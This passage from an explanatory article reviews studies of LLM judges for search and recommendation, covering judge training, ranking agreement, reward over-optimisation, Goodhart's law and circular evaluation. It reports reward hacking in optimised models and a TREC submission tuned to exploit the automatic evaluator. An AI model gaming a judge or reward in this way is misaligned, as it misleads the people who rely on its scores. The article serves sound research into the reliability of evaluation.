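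A good film critic could also argue both sides, and the LLM did so because it was instructed to, so this isn't a fault in itself. But a judge also has to pick the right side when it must choose, and Ziabari and colleagues tested this with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Without any training for the task, it predicted "play" three times as often as "skip", although the two were equally common in the data. The skipped titles were difficult cases because Netflix's recommender had chosen them for that viewer, and they generally looked like a good match.

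Better prompts helped only a little. Ziabari and colleagues measured accuracy with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "play" and "skip". Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of real cases it found. Asking Llama to reason briefly before answering raised macro-F1 by 4.21 per cent. Asking it to list the signs for and against a play stopped it from predicting "play" too often and made its predictions almost evenly balanced. But it got little better at telling which rows people would play, and macro-F1 rose by only 0.76 per cent.

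More elaborate instructions often made predictions worse. When one prompt told Llama to analyse the viewer's habits, give recent viewing more weight and check the time of day, the model predicted "play" 34 times as often as "skip", and macro-F1 fell by 29 per cent. The content of the prompt mattered more than its structure. Details of the current session, such as the time, were among the most useful to include. Longer histories helped up to a point, and Ziabari and colleagues settled on a limit of 50 events.

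Llama 3.1 8B is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model might choose better without training. The Netflix study doesn't test this, since it used the larger LLM to write arguments rather than make predictions.

### Training the judge on what viewers did

To improve the judge, Ziabari and colleagues made use of the same ability to argue both ways:

1. They gave a larger reasoning model, called the teacher, a viewer's history, a row and one of the two outcomes, and had it write a step-by-step argument for that outcome. They then did the same for the other outcome. One argument in each pair matched what the viewer did, and the other was counterfactual.
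2. They trained Llama to reproduce only the arguments and verdicts that matched what viewers did. This step, supervised fine-tuning, mainly teaches the model the format and vocabulary of the task.
3. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Here the preferred answer was the argument that matched the viewer's action. For the romantic and comic row, that was the argument for "skip".

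After many such pairs, Llama should learn when each reading of a history tends to be right. To see how much the arguments contributed, Ziabari and colleagues also trained versions of the judge on the verdicts alone. The table shows the change in macro-F1 from the untrained judge and the number of "play" predictions for each "skip" (1.0 would be balanced).

| Training | Verdicts only: change in macro-F1 | Plays per skip | With arguments: change in macro-F1 | Plays per skip |
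|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.01 | +4.21% | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning | +12.23% | 1.79 | +11.35% | 1.61 |
| DPO | +28.37% | 0.70 | +23.56% | 1.18 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | +30.58% | 0.78 | +32.19% | 1.05 |

The full recipe raised the judge's macro-F1 by 32.19 per cent, which put it within 0.1 per cent of the evaluator that Netflix already used. That evaluator is a neural network that relies on a large set of hand-built features, while the LLM judge needed only text logs.

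In the table, fine-tuning and DPO on bare verdicts had already produced a lift of 30.58 per cent, so most of the improvement came from learning what viewers did. The paired arguments, which Ziabari and colleagues regard as key to this result, contributed a smaller part of it. They also give engineers an explanation to read with each prediction. But the teacher model was given the outcome to defend when it wrote the examples, so Llama may have learned to write convincing explanations that aren't the real reasons for its predictions.

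The Netflix study reports only relative changes, so it is also hard to say how good the trained judge is. A judge that predicted "play" at random three times out of four would have a macro-F1 of about 0.47, and a 32 per cent lift would bring it to only 0.62. Llama may well have started above 0.47. The trained judge matches Netflix's existing evaluator, which is a good reason to consider replacing a complicated system with a simpler one, but both evaluators could still be wrong about many viewers. This also leaves open whether a play is the right thing to predict.

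### More favourable results

Penha and colleagues, also at Spotify, got a much more encouraging result in November 2025 using GPT-5. In their dataset, 51 people had given 31,236 ratings of how much they wanted to watch particular films, with 0 meaning no interest. The films came from 22 recommenders. GPT-5 read the details of up to 1,000 films from a person's history and predicted that person's interest in other films.

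Ranking 14 recommenders by GPT-5's predictions gave a rank correlation (tau) of 0.87 with the ranking from people's own ratings. This took about 100 predictions per person, and with only 10, tau was 0.56. The usual method, which hides part of each person's logged history and checks whether the recommender can find it, had a tau of only 0.33.

GPT-5 did much worse on individual films. Penha and colleagues compared pairs in which the person was interested in one film and not the other. GPT-5 gave the right film a higher score in 56 per cent of pairs, tied them in 26 per cent, and got them the wrong way round in 18 per cent. Giving it each film's genre, cast, plot and other details, rather than the title alone, improved agreement by only about one percentage point. Penha and colleagues also tried scoring 11 aspects separately, such as pacing and themes, and adding up the scores. Agreement rose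 to 69 per cent, but disagreement rose to 27 per cent, because the finer scale mostly broke ties, often the wrong way.

Otero and Parapar (July 2026) reported even closer agreement on rankings in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*. They had Llama 4 Scout write a description of each person's tastes, with instructions for judging films on that person's behalf. The same model then predicted ratings that the person had given but that it hadn't seen. On a scale up to 5, its average error was between 0.62 and 1.11 points, depending on whether it used the description, the person's past ratings or both. Yet tau for the ranking of recommenders was between 0.92 and 1.00. The model's error was smallest when it used past ratings alone, but it achieved a perfect tau on NDCG when it used both, with an average error of 0.91 points.

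Part of this agreement probably comes from the way both studies score recommenders. A film without a label counts as a miss, whether the labels come from people or from the LLM. In the study by Penha and colleagues, people had labelled 84 per cent of one recommender's top 100 films but only 7 per cent of another's. A recommender with so few labelled films will do badly in both rankings, however the LLM rates those films, so the two rankings would agree to some extent even if the LLM could not predict people's tastes at all.

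When Otero and Parapar let the LLM also grade recommended films that people hadn't rated, tau fell to between 0.77 and 0.82, which fits this explanation. They explain the drop differently. People mostly rate popular films, so a ranking based on those ratings favours recommenders that suggest popular films, and a fairer ranking should differ from it. Their results partly support this. When the judge used both the description and past ratings, the correlation between a recommender's score and the popularity of its suggestions fell by about 0.2. But on a collection limited to 10,000 popular books, the correlation rose when they scored recommenders by NDCG.

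A better test of a judge uses people's reactions to items that no recommender had picked for them. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* uses two such datasets, one in which about 1,400 people had left feedback on every one of 3,300 videos and another in which 290 shoppers had each rated 16 randomly chosen coats. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, tau for the ranking of recommenders was between 0.43 and 0.71 for videos and between 0.21 and 0.79 for coats, depending on the metric. The usual method, which relies on logged history, never got above 0.29. The LLM judge did better than that method, but less well than the film studies would suggest. The test involved fewer than ten recommenders, so a few swapped pairs can change tau a lot.

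In 2025, Fabbri and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's judgments of podcast recommendations with those of 47 listeners. Each listener saw three episodes from each of two recommenders, then said how well each episode fitted their interests and which recommender they preferred. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions using each person's profile. For single episodes, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its most common mistake was approving an episode that the listener didn't think was a good fit, which happened with 17 per cent of all episodes. It chose the same recommender as the listener in 31 of 47 cases, or 66 per cent, but with so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 50 to 80 per cent.

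The participants' comments help explain the misses. Some people wanted a narrow, familiar list and others wanted variety, which is one of the trade-offs from the Netflix study. Some said their profile left out their favourite hosts or reflected only their recent listening, and a judge that sees only the profile can't correct for those gaps.

Penha and colleagues also describe using an LLM judge to choose between two podcast recommenders, one of which had been corrected to stop it favouring popular shows. The corrected recommender scored lower than the other against logged history (0.30 to 0.51) but higher with the judge (0.89 to 0.73). Twenty employees compared the two and also preferred the corrected one. This is a good example of how such a judge can be useful, although it is a single comparison and the employees may not have been typical listeners.

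### Why ranking systems is easier

These results are compatible because, as in search, a judge's mistakes on individual cases can cancel out when it compares whole systems. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 people prefer recommender A and 400 prefer B, and a judge guesses each person's preference correctly 66 per cent of the time, as in the podcast study. If the judge is equally accurate for both groups, it correctly assigns 396 of A's supporters to A and mistakenly adds 136 of B's, so A wins by 532 votes to 468. The judge still picks the more popular recommender despite being wrong about 340 people. However, its mistakes shrink A's lead from 200 votes to 64, so it needs a large number of people to pick the right recommender reliably. With only 47 people, a judge like this would pick the wrong one about a third of the time.

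Now suppose the judge favours B, perhaps because B recommends famous titles that appeared often in the LLM's training data. It is right about 330 of B's 400 supporters but only 330 of A's 600. Its accuracy is still 66 per cent, but now B wins by 600 votes to 400, and adding more people wouldn't correct this. A team therefore can't use the judge's accuracy to tell whether it will rank recommenders correctly.

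In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (November 2026), Han and Kim found large differences of this kind between current models. The study covers chatbot answers, not recommendations, but it also compares LLM judges with individual users' preferences. Five LLMs judged 4,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, the user who asked the question had already picked a favourite. Han and Kim then ranked the nine systems that had written the answers.

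| Judge | Kappa with users' choices | Tau with users' ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

None of the five LLMs agreed closely with individual users, but two ranked the systems well. For 22 of the 23 pairs of systems where users had a clear preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably identified the preferred system from 25 comparisons. GPT-6 Luna failed to do so for 16 of the 23, even with up to 100 comparisons per pair.

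The larger Claude models agreed with users less often than the small one did. Han and Kim point out that this doesn't make the larger models' judgments less correct, since users can prefer a worse answer. But a more capable model isn't necessarily better at predicting what people will like. Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the team behind Chatbot Arena, the site that collected the votes, in which twelve LLMs judged the same pairs of answers. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the user agreed only 60.6 per cent of the time.

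How much this matters for tuning depends on how a team uses the judge. A team choosing between two finished recommenders only needs to know which is better, so a judge with a high tau on similar systems may be good enough. But a team that trains a ranker on the judge's labels relies on its judgments about which items particular people would like, and a high tau is weak evidence that those are accurate. If a listener's profile mentions only an interest in space, the judge may give every well-made episode about space the same high grade. The ranker then couldn't learn from those labels that this listener can't stand one of the hosts.

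## Why can a ranker get worse for people while its judge scores rise?

A ranker can get worse for people while its judge scores rise if the judge makes systematic errors and tuning leads the ranker to exploit them. Random errors do much less harm. They make a system look better than it is, but tuning usually still improves it for people.

As a system's judge score rises, its value to people can rise more slowly, level off, or fall. All three are drift, but the product gets worse only when its value falls. A team that watches only the judge's score can't tell which is happening, because the score rises in all three cases.

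### Picking the best of 100

Suppose a team has 100 candidates, such as versions of a ranker, and keeps the one with the highest judge score. Each candidate's value to people follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is that value plus an independent random error from the same distribution.

The winner's score averages about 3.55, but its value averages only 1.77. Value and error vary by the same amount, so on average each makes up half of the winner's score. If people had picked the best candidate themselves, its value would have averaged 2.51.

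The score is badly misleading here, but selecting by it still helps. A candidate picked at random would have an average value of 0. Searching through more candidates helps further, and the best of 1,000 by judge score has an average value of 2.29. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves more generally that when value and error are independent and normal, expected value always rises with the score. For each extra point of score, it rises by the variance of value divided by the sum of the variances of value and error, which is a half in this example.

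The rule can fail if some errors are rare but very large. Suppose one candidate document in 100 contains a copy of the query, which adds 10 points to its score on top of the usual random error. The top-scoring of 10 documents then has an average value of about 0.99, but the top-scoring of 100 averages only 0.77. This is because a set of 100 probably contains such a document, which wins however useless it is, while a set of 10 probably doesn't.

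### What training averages out and what it keeps

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an LLM judge's score as the sum of true value, bias (systematic error) and noise (random error). It defines reward hacking as optimisation that increases the bias while true value stalls or falls. If noise typically shifts a single label by a whole grade, averaging over a million similar labels reduces it to about a thousandth of a grade but doesn't reduce the bias.

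In a simplified example, a ranker can measure two unrelated things about a document, how useful it is and how many of the query's words it contains. Both follow the standard normal distribution. People care only about usefulness, but the judge's grade is usefulness plus half the word match, plus random error. With enough labels, the ranker learns to give word match half as much weight as usefulness, because that best predicts the grade. The table compares it with two older rankers when each picks the top document from 100.

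| Ranker | Judge's average score for the top document | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| Old ranker A: counts words as much as usefulness | 2.66 | 1.77 |
| Old ranker B: counts words a fifth as much | 2.70 | 2.46 |
| Trained on the judge's labels: counts words half as much | 2.80 | 2.24 |

Replacing ranker A with the trained ranker improves a team's product. Value even rises by more than the judge's score, so a biased judge doesn't always cause drift. Replacing ranker B also raises the judge's score but makes the product worse, even though the judge and the labels are the same. Ranker B was already better than the judge at ignoring surface words, and training on the judge's labels undid that advantage. Soboroff's warning that judges can become a ceiling for good rankers applies here too.

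The evidence that GPT-4o's mistakes are associated with query words makes this example plausible, but the numbers in the example are not estimates for a real search engine.

Experiments support the claim that random error is fairly harmless. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers to prompts, in place of people. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on those labels, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. When they randomised the labels so that 33.6 per cent were wrong, the best result still improved with more labels in much the same way, though slightly less regularly. Wrong labels were most likely when the two answers were similar in quality, where they do the least damage.

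*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of error in a recommender. The researchers trained a small language model to recommend Amazon beauty products, using scores from a conventional recommendation model as the reward. The conventional model takes the place of an LLM judge in training. They split each score into the item's average across all users and a remainder specific to the user, then trained on different parts. The hit rate is the share of 15,750 people whose top ten recommendations included the next item in their real history.

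| Reward used in training | Hit rate | Different items ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.0851 | 1,317 |
| Random numbers | 0.0849 | 1,313 |
| Full score | 0.0843 | 837 |
| Item's average only | 0.0318 | 32 |
| Full score minus item's average | 0.0813 | 1,830 |

Random numbers changed almost nothing, because they didn't push the model in any consistent direction. The item's average pushed it towards the same few products for everyone. This is an extreme test, since a reward that ignores the user is bound to produce impersonal recommendations. The damage was also much smaller with a different representation of items, where the hit rate fell only from 0.0899 to 0.0816.

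The full score gave a more realistic and more worrying result. The overall hit rate barely changed, but the number of different items ranked first fell by more than a third. People whose next item was moderately popular got worse recommendations, with hit rates falling by 9 to 56 per cent across the four main settings. Testing the scoring model alone would have given little warning, because it put 3,407 different items first when it ranked the whole catalogue directly. The range of first-ranked items narrowed only after another model had trained on its scores, which is a good reason to check the tuned system as well as the judge.

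### The over-optimisation curve

The best-known measurements of value rising and then falling come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, studied how far a team can optimise against an imperfect reward model before results get worse. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models, and tracked the gold reward.

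They optimised using reinforcement learning and best-of-*n*, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the KL divergence, which measures how much the optimised model's outputs differ in distribution from the starting model's. For best-of-*n* it is ln(*n*) − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward for best-of-*n* follows this curve:

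value = *d*(α − β*d*)

α sets how quickly value rises at the start, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, value peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to roughly the best of 1,400 answers. The best of 100 already gives 1.18, and the best of 60,000 gives only 1.16. The curve is quite flat near the peak, so a team with this curve would lose little by stopping early.

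Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to best-of-1,000 sampling, and it predicted the results well when they tested it up to best-of-60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, *d*(α − β log *d*), and needed a much larger KL divergence for the same gain. Larger reward models generally had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation, and more training data also helped.

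Later work found similar limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which need no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true value. In the 2026 experiments with the 70-billion-parameter model, Aouad and colleagues found that the highest value a team could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. More labels therefore allow more optimisation, but with steeply diminishing returns. In the simplest form of that law, squaring the number of comparisons raises the peak by only about 41 per cent.

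A search team can't use these curves to locate its own peak, because all three studies used a model in place of people and optimised written answers. A ranker that reorders a fixed shortlist has less room to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Picking one document from 100 corresponds to a *d* of about 1.9, which is below the peak in the example. The peak could come earlier if the search judge had worse systematic errors.

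Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the closest equivalent for a recommender in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to recommend industrial and scientific products from Amazon. When the reward depended only on whether the model named the item the person chose next, NDCG@10, a measure of ranking accuracy, reached 0.122. They also tried two proxy rewards: the similarity between the recommended and chosen items' text, and a conventional recommender's score. Both proxy rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, and NDCG@10 ended at 0.039 and 0.041 respectively.

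This is the clearest case here of a recommender getting worse as its reward rises, though neither proxy was an LLM judge and the researchers didn't fit a curve. The drop is also much larger than the one Li and colleagues found with the same type of recommender score, probably in part because they started from a model already fine-tuned on people's histories and took smaller training steps.

### Good-looking scores, poor choices

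Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested selection with real LLM judges. For each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, GPT-5 scored four answers from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer was selected. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with a set of reference scores, which many teams would consider good enough.

GPT-5's choices were much less impressive. It picked the best answer for 31.6 per cent of prompts, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Landesberg measured "recovery", the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves, where always picking the best answer scores 100 per cent. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0 per cent.

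The correlation was misleading because 74 per cent of the variation in GPT-5's scores, and 81 per cent in the reference scores, was between prompts. GPT-5's scores partly reflected which prompts had better answers overall, but that doesn't help to choose between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied in 67 per cent of comparisons.

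A search judge could easily have the same problem. It might give higher scores on average to results for a query about the Hubble telescope, which has many good results, than to results for an obscure query, which has few. That would raise its overall correlation with people's ratings. But it could still be poor at ordering the results for either query, and a ranker can only learn to order results within a query.

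Adding a deliberately bad answer to each set gave GPT-5 easy comparisons, which raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2 per cent, though GPT-5 was no better at telling the good answers apart. Including weak systems in a comparison inflates Kendall's tau in much the same way.

Landesberg then compared five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
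|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2's result suggests that a stronger judge can largely solve the problem, but this is uncertain because the reference scores came with the dataset and the study doesn't show that they were human votes. GPT-5.2 supplies the reference labels in some of the study's other experiments, so its scores here may partly reflect how closely it resembles whatever produced the reference scores.

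Comparing answers directly helped in some cases. On 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent when it compared the two answers instead of scoring each separately. But in small tests with four answers per prompt, comparing every pair led to worse choices than scoring each answer separately, for both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini.

Even GPT-5's weak choices were better than random ones, so value rose, but by much less than the correlation might lead a team to expect. Landesberg didn't train anything on the scores, so the study can't show whether value would eventually fall.

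### Goodhart's law, and when a proxy is safe

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the main threats to evaluating search with LLMs. The adage covers several problems, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton divide into four types using an earlier classification.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 candidates also selects for errors in a candidate's favour, so the score overstates the winner's value, but the choice still raises value.

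Causal Goodhart happens when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Relevant pages tend to contain the query's words because they are about the same subject. Adding those words to an irrelevant page doesn't make it relevant, and a ranker that promotes such pages gets higher scores from the judge without helping users.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship holds for ordinary items but fails for unusual ones. For example, longer answers might be better only up to a point, but a reward model trained on answers of normal length could learn that longer is always better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think this is the main reason their gold reward eventually fell.

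In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately manipulates the measure. This is a familiar problem in search because website owners want to rank highly. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 rounds in which authors rewrote documents to resemble those that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked highest. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the documents' quality separately. In all six subject areas, the correlation between quality and resemblance to the top-ranked documents fell, by between 0.02 and 0.11. Yet quality hardly changed in several areas, and in retail it rose. A measure can therefore become less trustworthy without the results getting worse, although in this study an LLM also judged quality.

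Optimising a non-trivial proxy without limit is completely safe from this kind of failure only if the proxy ranks all possible systems in the same order as the true goal, according to a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and others that Aouad and colleagues cite. No LLM judge is likely to meet that condition.

Limited optimisation is easier to justify, and *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) provides a way to estimate its benefits in advance. Several people rate a sample of items, and the team uses the ratings to predict how much human value it will gain by favouring items with high proxy scores. With *d* defined as before, the predicted gain is *Ad* + *Bd*², which has the same shape as the best-of-*n* curve. *A* depends on how closely the proxy's scores track people's ratings. *B* measures how the gain curves as selection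 moves towards the highest-scoring items, and a negative *B* means the gain is starting to level off. Two judges whose scores correlate equally well with people's ratings can have different values of *B*, so correlation alone can't predict the gain.

The method predicted gains on new items better than a formula using only *A*, including when GPT-4o judged summaries. But the tests stopped at a KL divergence of 0.10, below the 0.19 produced by picking the better of two items. When Choi and colleagues trained a language model with DPO, the gain was about half of what idealised selection would have given at the same KL divergence. A positive *A* is therefore a reason to start tuning cautiously, but it is weak evidence of how a heavily tuned ranker will turn out.

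A search or recommendation team can optimise a judge's score reasonably safely when three conditions hold. The judge must be able to tell better candidates from worse ones for the same query or user. Its errors must not correlate with a feature that the ranker can learn or a publisher can add. The ranker must keep producing results similar to those on which people have checked the judge. A judge with large random errors can meet all three conditions, even though a more accurate judge with one systematic error may not. The third condition is the hardest to maintain because every round of tuning changes the results that the ranker puts first.

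## What happens when the ranker and the evaluator use the same judge?

When a ranker uses the same judge as its evaluator, the evaluator's scores can rise to near perfect and become a poor guide to which systems people prefer. Clarke and Dietz found that adding an LLM judge to search systems improved their results for people, but the judge then agreed less with people about which systems were best.

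Circular evaluation means scoring a system with the same judge that helped to build it, or with a closely related one. Dietz and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the evaluator's assumptions and the system's design reinforce each other. This can cause trouble even if the judge isn't unusually bad, because the evaluation can't reveal mistakes that the ranker and the evaluator share.

### Grading and ranking are the same task

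An LLM grades a passage by reading it alongside a query and estimating how relevant it is. It can rank 100 passages by grading each one and sorting them by grade. Soboroff concludes that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem", and points out that one could even treat a search engine's output as the truth and measure the human assessor against it.

A list sorted by a judge's grades is in the best possible order according to that judge. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, a 2026 workshop paper by Dietz, illustrates the problem with BM25, the standard word-matching method. If the organisers of a test defined the relevant documents for each query as BM25's own top 20, BM25 would get a perfect score, but nobody would conclude that it was the perfect search system. Faggioli and colleagues similarly warned in 2023 that an LLM that both ranks and grades would get an inflated score, possibly a perfect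 one.

An experiment from before LLMs shows how this can mislead. In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues labelled randomly chosen documents from TREC's pools as relevant, then ranked the search systems using those labels. The best systems ranked among the worst. A later analysis explained that the random labels in effect rewarded systems for retrieving the same documents as everyone else, while the best systems had found good documents that others missed. Soboroff concludes that when one system's output is treated as the truth, the evaluation measures how similar other systems are to it.

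*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested how far ranking and judging overlap by using eight existing rankers as judges. The rankers came from three families and had between 220 million and 32 billion parameters. On five years of TREC data, they did at least as well as UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, in roughly 40 to 50 per cent of comparisons. A model built to rank can therefore be a competitive judge without redesign.

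Meng and colleagues then had the rankers judge one another's results. Each tended to score its own results highest, followed by those of rankers in its own family. For example, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the RankLLaMA ranker each scored its own results highest and the other's second highest. This is what we would expect from the BM25 analogy, since each ranker had sorted its results by its own estimates.

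The rankers' scores for other families are more informative. RankLLaMA and an older family, monoT5, each rated the other second best. Rank1 writes out its reasoning before it decides, and both rated it much lower, in some cases close to plain BM25. Human labels put it well above BM25. A judge can therefore undervalue a ranker that works differently from itself, even when people find the results useful.

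One remedy is to give the judge information that the ranker lacks. Soboroff accepts that a model trained on human judgments for the test queries could fairly measure systems that haven't seen those judgments. Using a larger model for judging than for ranking is a weaker version of this remedy. The advantage disappears if the team later ranks with the larger model too, and it shrinks if the team trains a small ranker on the larger model's labels.

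### When every system uses the judge

Clarke and Dietz simulated what would have happened if every team at TREC 2024 had used UMBRELA in its search system. They had 75 systems to work with, and the simulation had four steps:

1. They took the passages that each system had returned, along with the grades that UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, had already given them.
2. They sorted each system's passages by UMBRELA's grade and kept passages with the same grade in their original order. Any team could have added this step to its own system.
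3. They scored the reordered results using the human assessors' grades. The reordering consistently improved them.
4. They scored the same results using UMBRELA's grades and compared the two rankings of systems.

The table shows the agreement between people and UMBRELA about the order of the systems, measured by Kendall's tau.

| Systems compared | Tau, results as submitted | Tau, results reordered by UMBRELA |
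|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs that people and UMBRELA ranked in opposite orders rose from 8 to 18 per cent. Scores also became badly inflated. Twelve of the reordered systems had an NDCG above 0.95 using UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 using human grades.

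The scores are inflated because a system that sorts its passages by UMBRELA's grades can lose marks only if its retrieval stage missed passages that UMBRELA grades highly. Suppose UMBRELA gives its top grade to 40 passages for some query. Any such system that retrieves at least ten of them will have a perfect NDCG for its top ten results, whichever ten it shows. People might find nine of one system's ten passages useful and only five of another's, but both systems would get the same score.

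The fall in tau from 0.84 to 0.63 is harder to interpret, because sorting every system's results by the same grades makes the systems more alike and so harder for any judge to rank. Some of the fall might have happened even with an independent judge. Clarke and Dietz didn't score the reordered results with an unrelated LLM, which could have separated this effect from the effect of using the same judge twice.

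The results for the best systems are weaker evidence than they seem. Agreement on how to rank the top 20 was already poor before the reordering, and the reordering put only about seven more of their 190 pairs in the wrong order. The negative figure for the top five comes from only ten pairs of systems and 27 queries. The inflated scores and the wider disagreement across the top 60 are much stronger evidence that circular evaluation is unreliable.

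### Systems built to please the judge

Clarke's team had also entered a real submission at TREC 2024 that was designed to exploit the automatic evaluation. They collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary rankings and had GPT-4o grade them. GPT-4o then compared the highest-graded documents in pairs. The team sorted the documents first by those comparisons, then by grade, then by the preliminary rankings. The submission ranked 5th under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under the human assessors' grades.

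The team used the same underlying model as UMBRELA but a different prompt, which Faggioli and colleagues had published. So keeping the evaluator's exact prompt secret would have given little protection.

Another submission from the same team did much better. It used an LLM prompt to reorder the organisers' baseline results, which moved the baseline from 9th to 4th place by human grades and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's. UMBRELA thus ranked both of the team's submissions near the top, and only the human grades distinguished the very good one from the middling one. The first submission's 28th place doesn't show that GPT-4o made it worse, since Clarke and Dietz don't report how its preliminary rankings would have scored without it.

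*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in systems that search for documents and then write a report with citations. An automatic evaluator running on Llama 3.3 70B checked how many facts from a list each report covered and whether the citations supported the sentences. Human assessors had written the list without help from an LLM.

The researchers built a report-writing system and gave it three kinds of knowledge about the evaluation: what the evaluator measured, the instructions given to the LLM, and the list of facts. Each kind raised at least some of the scores. The list of facts made the largest difference. When the system also used the evaluator's instructions to filter its sentences, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

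The researchers don't regard these scores as real achievements. It is less clear whether the reports improved. When they compared two reports on one topic, they disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. One researcher found the citations more trustworthy in the report tuned to the evaluator. One pair of reports is too little evidence for a firm conclusion, but it suggests that a system can become somewhat better even when its score is misleading.

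Variants of the same system then took part in TREC 2025, which gave clearer evidence that the automatic scores had stopped being informative. In one task, an automatic evaluator gave the variants' citations nearly identical scores, between 0.97 and 0.99. In another task, human assessors found large differences between methods, with citation scores ranging from 0.59 to 0.80. The comparison is indirect because the two tasks weren't identical.

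This can happen without anyone cheating. A team might by chance use a model or prompt similar to the evaluator's, or have an LLM list the facts it predicts a good report should contain. If the organisers also use an LLM to draft their list of facts, the two lists are likely to overlap.

### Do LLM judges favour LLM rankers in general?

Balog and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that LLM judges favour any ranker built on an LLM, which would make circularity a much wider problem. They used queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 rounds and had several rankers reorder BM25's top 100 passages. For comparison, they built a ranking from the human assessors' labels, with the highest-graded passages at the top, and made worse versions of it by swapping some of its best results with its worst.

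The table shows NDCG@10 for some of the rankings on the 2019 queries.

| Ranking | Using people's labels | Using Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a ranker trained for the task | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing passages in pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Built from people's labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Built from people's labels, top and bottom results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

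When people judged the results, both human-built rankings scored higher than all seven LLM rankers. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored every LLM ranker above both human-built rankings. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias in favour of LLM-based rankers.

Their own figures suggest a partly different explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels raised the LLM rankers' scores by 0.185 to 0.214, but they also raised the score of BM25, which doesn't use an LLM, by 0.206. Most of the increase therefore looks like general leniency. However, the LLM rankers had less room to improve, since NDCG can't exceed 1, so an equal increase might still hide some favouritism. Unusually, the score of the ranking built from people's labels fell.

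That ranking started with an advantage because the labels used to score it were also used to build it. This is circular evaluation with a person as the judge. If a second person had graded the passages, the ranking would probably have scored lower too.

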